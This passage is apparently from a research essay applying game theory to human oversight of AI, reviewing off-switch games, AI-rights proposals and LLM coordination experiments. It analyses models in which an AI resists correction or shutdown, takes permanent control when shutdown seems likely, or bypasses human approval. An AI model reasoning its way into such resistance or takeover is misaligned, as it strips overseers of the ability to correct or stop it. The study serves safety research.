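If the human grants latitude, the AI gets 4 by accepting correction and 3 by resisting it. Likewise, if the AI accepts correction, the human does better by granting latitude, so accepting and granting latitude form an equilibrium, called the deference equilibrium. But an AI that expects restriction gets 2 by resisting and 0 by accepting, and a human who expects resistance gets 2 by restricting and 0 by granting latitude. Resisting and restricting therefore form a second equilibrium, the distrust equilibrium, in which each side gets 2 less than under deference.

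If the AI thinks the human will grant latitude with probability p, accepting earns it 4p on average and resisting earns it 3p + 2(1 − p). Accepting is better only if p is above 2/3. The human needs to be equally confident that the AI will accept before granting latitude is the better choice. A player who is the only one to switch loses 1 if both were deferring and 2 if both were distrusting, so distrust is risk-dominant.

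The best replies in this game are the same as in a two-player minimum-effort game with a cost ratio of two thirds. Fixed pairs in Sydney played at that ratio and finished well below the top effort. If both sides adjust in small steps at the same rate, they reach deference only if the AI's initial probability of accepting and the human's initial probability of granting latitude add up to more than 4/3. About 78% of all starting points lead to distrust.

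### When exploiting trust pays more than returning it

If exploiting the other side earns either the AI or the human 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The AI does better by resisting whether the human gives it latitude (5 rather than 4) or restricts it (2 rather than 0), and the human likewise always does better by restricting. Mutual distrust is therefore the only equilibrium. The players cannot settle on trust, whatever their early history, because even a player who is certain of the other's trust gains by exploiting it.

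The change comes when T, the payoff from exploiting the other player's trust, reaches 4, the payoff from returning it. Below that point, a player needs to be at least 2/(6 − T) confident that the other will do their part before doing their own. This threshold rises from 67% when T is 3 to 80% at 3.5 and 95% at 3.9. We can therefore tell whether history could matter in a published model by checking whether a player who is sure of the other's cooperation does better by returning it or by exploiting it.

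This test assumes that players consider only the current round. If they expect to meet again, and each would answer one betrayal with permanent distrust, a player who betrays gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Trust can then be an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma if the chance of another round is always at least one third. Permanent distrust is still an equilibrium too, so repetition can again make both a good and a bad outcome possible.

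### Conflict as a prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with human ones, will face a prisoner's dilemma by default. They have in mind AIs that can plan strategically and do serious damage but cannot be sure of defeating humanity. They treat "humans" and "AIs" as one player each. Either side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals:

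| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These payoffs are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes over the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some resources, that striking first is an advantage, and that mutual attack is the most destructive outcome.

In this model, an attack by humans includes ordinary shutdown and retraining, so an AI that accepts correction gets nothing. Humans have a reason to attack because a company loses money on an AI that partly pursues its own goals. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with an overlap of 80%. The law lets the owner delete or retrain the first AI, the authorities would support the owner if it resisted, and the AI can foresee all this.

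The model fails the test for history dependence because a surprise attack is worth 5,000, more than the 3,000 from mutual peace. If a surprise attack were worth less than 3,000, perhaps because it destroyed more of the resources at stake, the game would be a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible, including an assurance game, which is another name for a stag hunt. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, which is a sensible way to test a remedy but does not establish that conflict is the default.

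Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, they argue, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be deleted works only for some payoffs. In their example, when humans exploit an obedient AI, the right raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would earn it 1,000, and humans still prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would earn them 3,000. But if exploiting an obedient AI were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no transfer could give the AI more than 1,000 and still leave humans with more than 3,000. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and an AI that expected this would have the same reason to attack as before.

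### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each such trade earns each side 3. Either side can still attack in any round, which ends the game with the payoffs in the table above. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned each side 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack would earn.

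Peaceful trade is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, and Salib and Goldstein call the resulting game a stag hunt. The rights turn a game where trust is impossible into one where it depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein are optimistic about those expectations because long-run trade is worth far more than conflict, so both payoff dominance and risk dominance favour peace.

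How much more it must be worth follows from their numbers. If trade is worth V to each side in total, a player should trade only if the probability that the other side will do so is above 1,000/(V − 4,000):

| Rounds of trade | Total value to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

At 1,667 rounds peace is possible but extremely fragile, and it becomes risk-dominant only beyond 2,000. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. But with a constant discount factor δ, trade is never worth more than 3/(1 − δ) in total. If δ is below 0.9994, no number of rounds makes trade worth more than a surprise attack. A small constant risk that trade will break down for some other reason has the same effect, and in this example even 0.1% per round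 is enough to keep trade worth less than a surprise attack.

Law could also help by changing expectations. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AIs rights would show them that humans value trade and intend to continue it. Similarly, Brandts and Cooper's students may have taken a public rise in the bonus as a sign that it was time to try again.

One objection is that trade prevents conflict only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that is better at every task may gain by leaving some tasks to people, because it can then spend its own time and computing power on more valuable ones. They accept that this could fail, for instance if keeping humans alive used energy that the AI valued more than human work.

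Another objection is that rights make AIs stronger. An AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed peace, and humans who foresaw this might attack early. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, and would have humans invest in defences that keep an attack unattractive. They add that rights can at worst delay a conflict with AIs of this kind, since without rights it is practically certain. That reply assumes the default game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, peace is possible without new rights, and the wealth that rights bring could make a surprise attack more attractive.

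### How fear of shutdown can justify itself

In Salib and Goldstein's default game the AI attacks whatever it expects of humans. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an AI whose choice can depend on how likely humans are to shut it down. The AI earns one unit of reward per step while it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead pay a cost C once to take control permanently, and the attempt always succeeds. If γ is its discount factor, taking control is better when

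C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99, the formula gives these limits:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost at which taking control pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | never pays |
| 0.5% | 32 |
| 1% | 49 |
| 2% | 65 |
| 5% | 82 |

If taking control subtracts 50 from the AI's payoff, the AI cooperates when it expects a 1% chance of shutdown per step but takes control when it expects 2%. Humans who shut AIs down more readily because they fear a takeover can therefore cause one. Saklakov holds the AI's incentive to take control fixed in the formal analysis but notes that an expected shutdown would increase it.

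Saklakov then lets the human choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first, and finds that peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would be worse off fighting a human who trusts it. This is the same test as before, but the two models give different answers because the AI has different reasons to fight in each. Saklakov's AI takes control only to avoid shutdown, so it has no reason to fight humans who would never shut it down. In Salib and Goldstein's model the winner also gains the loser's resources, so the AI would attack even humans who left it alone.

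### Deferring out of uncertainty

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI has a reason to accept shutdown that does not depend on reciprocity. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. The human and the AI both receive the value of the action if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, but only the human knows that value.

Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth 4 with probability 60% and −5 with probability 40%. Acting at once yields 0.4 on average, while waiting for the human yields 2.4, because she will block the action if it is harmful. The AI defers because it is unsure what the human wants, and she knows.

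Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) point out in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that the human in their model isn't an active player. She follows a fixed rule, and the AI predicts her response. Expecting an AI to resist cannot lead her to restrict it, so the game has no equilibrium in which her distrust and the AI's confirm each other.

Experience can weaken deference in this model if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the AI's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and they use β to measure how erratic the human's decisions are. They prove that the AI waits only if μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β both equal 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If it then learns enough about the human's preferences to halve σ, the range shrinks to between −0.125 and 0.125. A long record can therefore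 leave the AI confident enough to act alone, whereas in a stag hunt a good record makes each side more willing to rely on the other.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. In 2025, Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept a rational human who shares the AI's payoffs. In their main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code it has written is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

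| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. The user again allows the code only on version 2.0. This still avoids the crash worth −5 but no longer blocks the legacy code worth +3, so the average payoff rises to 7/4.

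The AI therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, although it has exactly the same goal as the user. Giving the user more information can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, but waits only half the time if she knows the full number. Limited communication can also make the AI wait less often. If the AI can tell the user everything it has seen, however, always waiting is as good as any other plan.

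This bypassing is part of the best joint plan and involves no distrust. But a human who does not know the plan could easily mistake the bypassing for resistance. In a game like the one at the start of this section, she would then have a reason to restrict the AI.

### Several agents under one off switch

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether AIs that would each wait for a human when acting alone still wait in a group. In their example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign if its agent waits for her. She knows what the campaigns are worth but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, so their combined value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1.

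If the other agent has scrapped its campaign, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). When both campaigns are possible, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the first agent's listed first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Scrapping a campaign is never the best reply, so the table omits it. Each agent expects a higher payoff if both wait than if both launch. But an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. The first agent therefore prefers to launch whatever the second does. The second would wait if the first waited, but it prefers to launch if the first launches. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both agents launch without waiting for the manager.

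Waiting together is not an equilibrium here, because the first agent gains 0.02 by exploiting the second's restraint. This outcome is therefore not a weak-link failure. The second agent has the incentives of a stag hunt, but the first has those of a prisoner's dilemma, and one such player is enough to prevent the good outcome.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues used an example that is much closer to a weak-link game. Two nations' AI systems detect a cyber threat, and each can act at once or wait for human approval. Each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and a system should wait if it believes the chance that the other will wait is greater than one third.

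Two systems can easily meet that condition. But if there were fifteen, and any one of them acting would spoil the benefit of waiting for all the others, each would have to be 92% confident that each of the others would wait, assuming they chose independently. That case would be more like the large groups in the 1990 experiments, which all fell to the lowest effort.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of joint action is the sum of the separate values, agents that would wait alone also wait in a group. A small departure from this sum can make them act. With σ and β equal to 1, an agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 would wait, because that is below the limit of 0.5. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15 and the other agent is certain to act, its own action is worth 0.55, so it acts too.

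### Payoffs and power outside the laboratory

In the experiments, everyone saw the same payoff table and nobody could change it, but developers partly choose an AI's payoffs through training. In the game at the start of this section, raising the AI's payoff for accepting correction under restriction from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence it needs in the human to accept correction from two thirds to one half. If developers raise that payoff above 2, the AI accepts correction no matter what the human does, and the distrust equilibrium disappears. Saklakov reaches the same result by making takeover damage the AI's own goals so much that the AI never gains from it.

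Changing the AI's payoffs through training removes the AI's reason for distrust but not necessarily the human's, because she also has to know that the training worked. She still needs to be more than two thirds sure that the AI will accept correction before she grants it latitude. Saklakov warns that humans may shut down even a well-aligned AI if they can't tell that it is safe, and that checking an advanced AI's incentives may take an impractical amount of computation.

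Human and AI are also unequal in power, and the balance can change during the game. Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs that humans can always switch off, as well as AIs that could overpower humanity with little loss to themselves. If resistance is sure to fail and would leave the AI worse off, accepting correction is its best choice whatever it expects the human to do. As the AI grows stronger, it may do better by resisting a restriction than by accepting it, which creates the distrust equilibrium. If it grows stronger still, exploiting latitude may give it a payoff above 4, and distrust is then the only equilibrium.

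We may therefore learn little about the later stages from a good record in the early one. An AI that accepts correction while it has no alternative gives weak evidence of how it will act when it has one, as did the Texas students who chose the highest effort while it was free.

Laboratory players could also test one another at little risk, because a failed attempt cost them a few cents and they could try again in the next round. An AI that resists a shutdown could end the game for good. Suppose a human and an AI are stuck in distrust, earning 2 each per round, and the human considers giving the AI more latitude with ten rounds left. If the AI accepts shutdown, both earn 4 in every round. If it resists and the human can go back to restricting it, she loses only 2, so the attempt is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of success is above 9%. If it resists and she can never restrict it again,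 she earns nothing from then on, so the chance of success must be above 50%. With a hundred rounds left, the threshold falls to 1% if she can recover from failure but stays at 50% if she can't.

A human overseer can start by giving an AI latitude on tasks where she can undo any damage, just as Weber's groups began with two players before growing. But an AI that would resist her only when it could win permanently would behave well on all of these tasks.

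## Which equilibrium trained models reach

In two experiments, Overman and Bayati trained pairs of learners to play the Oversight Game. In both, the pairs learned to ask and oversee where there was danger. But the training conditions favoured that outcome, and neither experiment started a pair in neglect.

### The gridworld

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths on a 10-by-12 grid called Lavaland. They then froze its policy and placed lava across its usual route at three points. When the agent asked and a simulated human oversaw, the agent took a random step that avoided the lava. The simulated human could therefore recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal.

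Both players began by intervening in about half of all steps, and each then adjusted its own policy to increase their shared reward. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Each player's intervention rate settled at 28.2% of steps, and the agent still reached the goal.

Neglect was never a likely outcome here, because the human began by overseeing about half the time, and asking was worthwhile as long as the human oversaw more than about 0.2% of the time.

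Violations also fell to zero in the version with private costs, where overseeing cost ten times as much as asking. After training, the AI asked in about 40% of steps and the human oversaw in about 32%, so in at least 8% of steps the AI made a request that the human did not examine. The players had not fully learned to match each other, probably because a wasted request cost so little that training hardly discouraged it.

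### The tool-use test

The second experiment used language models. Overman and Bayati took 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email, smart locks and payment services, and had another model turn each into a sequence of about ten steps. On average, two steps in each sequence were risky, usually because the user's instructions left something out. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model played the AI and the human. Each copy had its own small set of trainable weights and trained on 114 of the scenarios.

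The table gives average rates over ten runs, with the final rates measured on the other 30 scenarios:

| | Start of training | AI asks, after training | Human oversees, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% | 2.7% |

None of these runs ended in neglect. In every run, the AI asked at 97.9% or more of risky steps. The largest error was unnecessary asking, at 19.3% of safe steps in one run. However, Overman and Bayati describe these as the ten successful runs and don't report whether any others failed. A failed run that had settled into neglect would have been especially informative.

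### Why these pairs reached deference

The players had good reason to expect effort from each other from the start, because the AI was prompted to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action might be risky or irreversible, and the overseer was given similar advice. This is probably why both intervened at about 85% of risky steps when training began.

They needed much less confidence than that. Asking and overseeing each reduced the reward by 3, while a violation reduced it by 18 to 50 and usually had a 70% to 95% chance of happening without oversight. The expected harm was therefore between about 13 and 48, so each player's effort was worthwhile if the other did its part at least 6% to 24% of the time, depending on the scenario. Training credited each step with its own reward, so these one-step thresholds should be a fair guide to what the models learned.

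Each player also chose at random in 10% of steps during training. These random choices let a pair discover what asking and overseeing achieve together, but they probably could not have moved a pair out of complete neglect. If half of them were to oversee, a human who otherwise never oversaw would do so 5% of the time, below the 6% needed even for the greatest harm. The result therefore depended on the high starting rates as well as the payoffs.

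The shared reward also helped, because the better equilibrium is never the riskier one when players share a reward. But a real supervisor may not count the AI's costs as her own.

Using two copies of one model probably made coordination easier as well, since both would tend to treat the same steps as risky. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could match one another's answers without communicating. Models from the same family did substantially better than mixed groups. Models often matched each other as well as people did, but did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. A person and a model may therefore disagree about which steps need attention even if both are trying to coordinate. The person may also get tired or stop paying attention when nothing goes wrong.

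### Language models in the weakest-link game

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested language models in the weakest-link game itself. Ten players, in two groups of five, each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received

2 · (lowest effort among all ten) − own effort.

The cost ratio was one half, as in the 1990 experiments, so an extra unit of effort was worthwhile only if a player was about 93% confident that each of the other nine would match it. Each game lasted three rounds, and most models played 50 games in the standard version. The 41 models all had publicly available weights and ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

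Effort was within 20% of the best outcome in 64% of cases, a much higher share than Kumar and colleagues report for any other game. Average effort was between 9.9 and 10.0 for small models such as Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-1B, and ranged from 6.1 to 9.5 for larger ones, including OLMo-3.1-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4.

These high efforts are weak evidence that the models trusted one another. The same small models also chose near the maximum in games where that was a mistake. In one, each player needed to contribute only about 1.25 tokens per round to avoid a disaster, but the models contributed between 8.7 and 9.8. They seem to choose large numbers whatever the rules are. The standard prompt also included a statement that the best outcome was for everyone to choose 10. An alternative wording without this statement made no clear difference, but that comparison pooled all six games in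 the study.

Kumar and colleagues measured average effort, which can be high even when coordination fails. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, but the nine lose 10 points each and the tenth earns nothing.

The games were also too short to show whether effort would fall. The Texas students in the 1990 study started at the equivalent of 7 on this scale, and their groups took a few rounds to fall to the lowest minimum. An average over three rounds can't distinguish a stable group from one that is starting to decline. Group size had no clear effect on how close models came to the best outcome, but this result again pools all six games, so it doesn't show that large groups of models avoid the coordination failure seen in large human groups.

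Across the games, asking models to consider what the other players were thinking brought play slightly closer to the best outcome, but asking them to reason step by step did not. Kumar and colleagues also wrote a prompt for a group discussion before each choice, but they do not report whether discussion changed play.

### What high effort predicted about teamwork

Kumar and colleagues then had each model staff four teams that analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report on a shared budget. The teams handled data, modelling, evaluation and writing in turn, so poor work at one stage could spoil the next. Another model graded the reports from 0 to 1 on three measures. The table shows how each score changed when a model's average effort in the weakest-link game was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for the other games and the model's general ability:

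| Measure | Main analysis | Game behaviour estimated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.019 | +0.017 |
| Quality | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| Completeness | −0.096 | −0.022 (not clearly different from zero) |

Models that made more effort in the game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but of slightly lower quality. Even these small effects are less certain than they look. The analysis treats 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions as separate observations, but each model's game behaviour is the same in all of its combinations. The comparison is therefore between only 41 models, and the analysis uses eleven of their characteristics to explain their scores. So far, then, the game is a poor guide to which models work well together.

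### Learners in the stag hunt

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) covers eighteen two-player games with more than one equilibrium, including some where the players prefer different equilibria. Conventional "dense" models, which use all their weights for every word, coordinated in 17% to 33% of pairings. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so in 44% to 56%, about as often as people. Like people, they favoured the equilibrium that was better for both players.

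Training settings can also change which equilibrium learners reach, even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), pairs of learners played a stag hunt over many steps. Pairs with little aversion to risk settled on hunting stag and earned about 60 together, while strongly risk-averse pairs settled on hunting hare and earned about 20. The stag hunters did much worse when a partner began to act erratically, but the hare hunters were hardly affected. Training an AI to be cautious about its partner's mistakes could therefore make it more likely to settle on the worse equilibrium.

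*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports that most pairings of simulated learners reached the stag equilibrium, but in repeated play the AI learners drifted towards choosing each action half the time instead of settling on one.

### How groups of models adjust over rounds

In the long human experiments, success depended on whether the players at the minimum raised their effort or the others lowered theirs. We don't have the same measurements for language models, but Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied how models adjust in a different game. In Group Binary Search, each player submits a number each round, and the group has 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

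The models overreacted. When the total was off by 100, groups of models corrected it by about 139 on average, while human groups corrected it by about 77. In large groups, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, which made the problem easier for the rest, but no model did this in any condition.

People also improved with practice, needing about 0.6 fewer rounds with each new game when they learned the size of their error. Most models stayed about the same and one became clearly slower, even though their prompts included the record of earlier rounds and games.

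Such volatility would be damaging in a weakest-link game. If ten players have reached the top effort and each has a 2% chance of dropping in any round, the group has only a 13% chance of getting through ten rounds without a drop. But players at the top of a weakest-link game only have to repeat their last choice, whereas players searching for a target have to keep changing their numbers until they find it.

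Maini and colleagues also got a model to switch numbers less often by rewarding it for staying with the same one. This shows that developers can change the habit, but not that the model learned when to stay with a number. The models they compared with people date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Models that don't help when helping is free

When effort was free, most of the Texas students immediately chose the highest level. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model each worked on tasks that required information held by other copies. Sharing carried no penalty, and every copy was instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

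Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but its more capable relative o3 reached only 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of each exchange at a time:

| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
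| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

With replies automated, o3 did almost as well as the program, which shows it could ask for what it needed and finish its tasks. With requests automated, it still did badly because it often failed to share what others had asked for. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly either way and seems to have had trouble with the task itself.

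Neither choosing 7 nor sharing information carried a penalty, but the students could gain personally from choosing 7, while a model that shared information gained nothing unless it adopted the group's goal as instructed. A small bonus for sharing improved cooperation in the models that had withheld information. All eight models in the study date from 2025, so their scores may not describe current systems.

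Oversight might fail because an AI expects the human to ignore its request, as in the neglect equilibrium, and so doesn't ask. But an AI might also fail to ask when it knows the human is listening. A better record of human attention would help only in the first case.

### Do models follow precedent?

A model's history can be stored in its weights, through training, or in a prompt that describes earlier rounds. History in the prompt is lost once the prompt no longer includes it, so the amount of memory a designer provides partly determines whether early play can have a lasting effect. For this reason, *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of how conventions form among models, excludes unlimited memory, which would keep the first interactions informative forever.

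Models often follow what others have done. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 17 choices between competing words or writing habits. An AI agent's choice usually depended on how common each option already was on the page where it was writing, especially for newly invented names. But the records don't show what the agents had read, so this evidence for copying is indirect.

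A bad precedent can also last. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 was particularly unforgiving in repeated games. It defected permanently after one bad experience with its partner, even if the partner cooperated afterwards.

Experimenters have also invented the history, which gives a cleaner test. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), models saw three records in which players had all used the same made-up label, either "sol" or "vel". Qwen2.5-32B then favoured the label it had seen in all 30 "sol" trials and all 30 "vel" trials. Yi, another model, followed "sol" in only half of its trials and "vel" in 22 of 30. Both labels were equally good, though, so following the precedent could not leave anyone worse off.

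*When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) varies the history in a game where each player's benefit depends on how many others take part. Models came closer to the predicted equilibrium after a steady trend than after a history that rose and fell. The study measures how far play departs from that prediction, but does not test whether good and bad openings lead players to different equilibria.

Stag-hunt experiments with language models have mostly varied factors other than the history of play. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares a standard version of the game with a riskier one that has different payoffs. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), groups of four exchange one-word messages before choosing, and every five-round trial begins with an empty history. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) comes closer to varying history because it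 gives players false information about past play, but it tests how well coordination survives unreliable information.

None of these studies keeps the payoffs fixed and varies whether models' early history is good or bad to see if they settle in the better or the worse equilibrium. Overman and Bayati's tool-use game could test this. In the smart-lock example, effort is worthwhile for each player only if the other does its part at least about 10% of the time. If both players started at 5%, including random choices, each would learn to make less effort, and the pair should end in neglect. The actual runs began at 85%, and the same payoffs should lead to deference from there.
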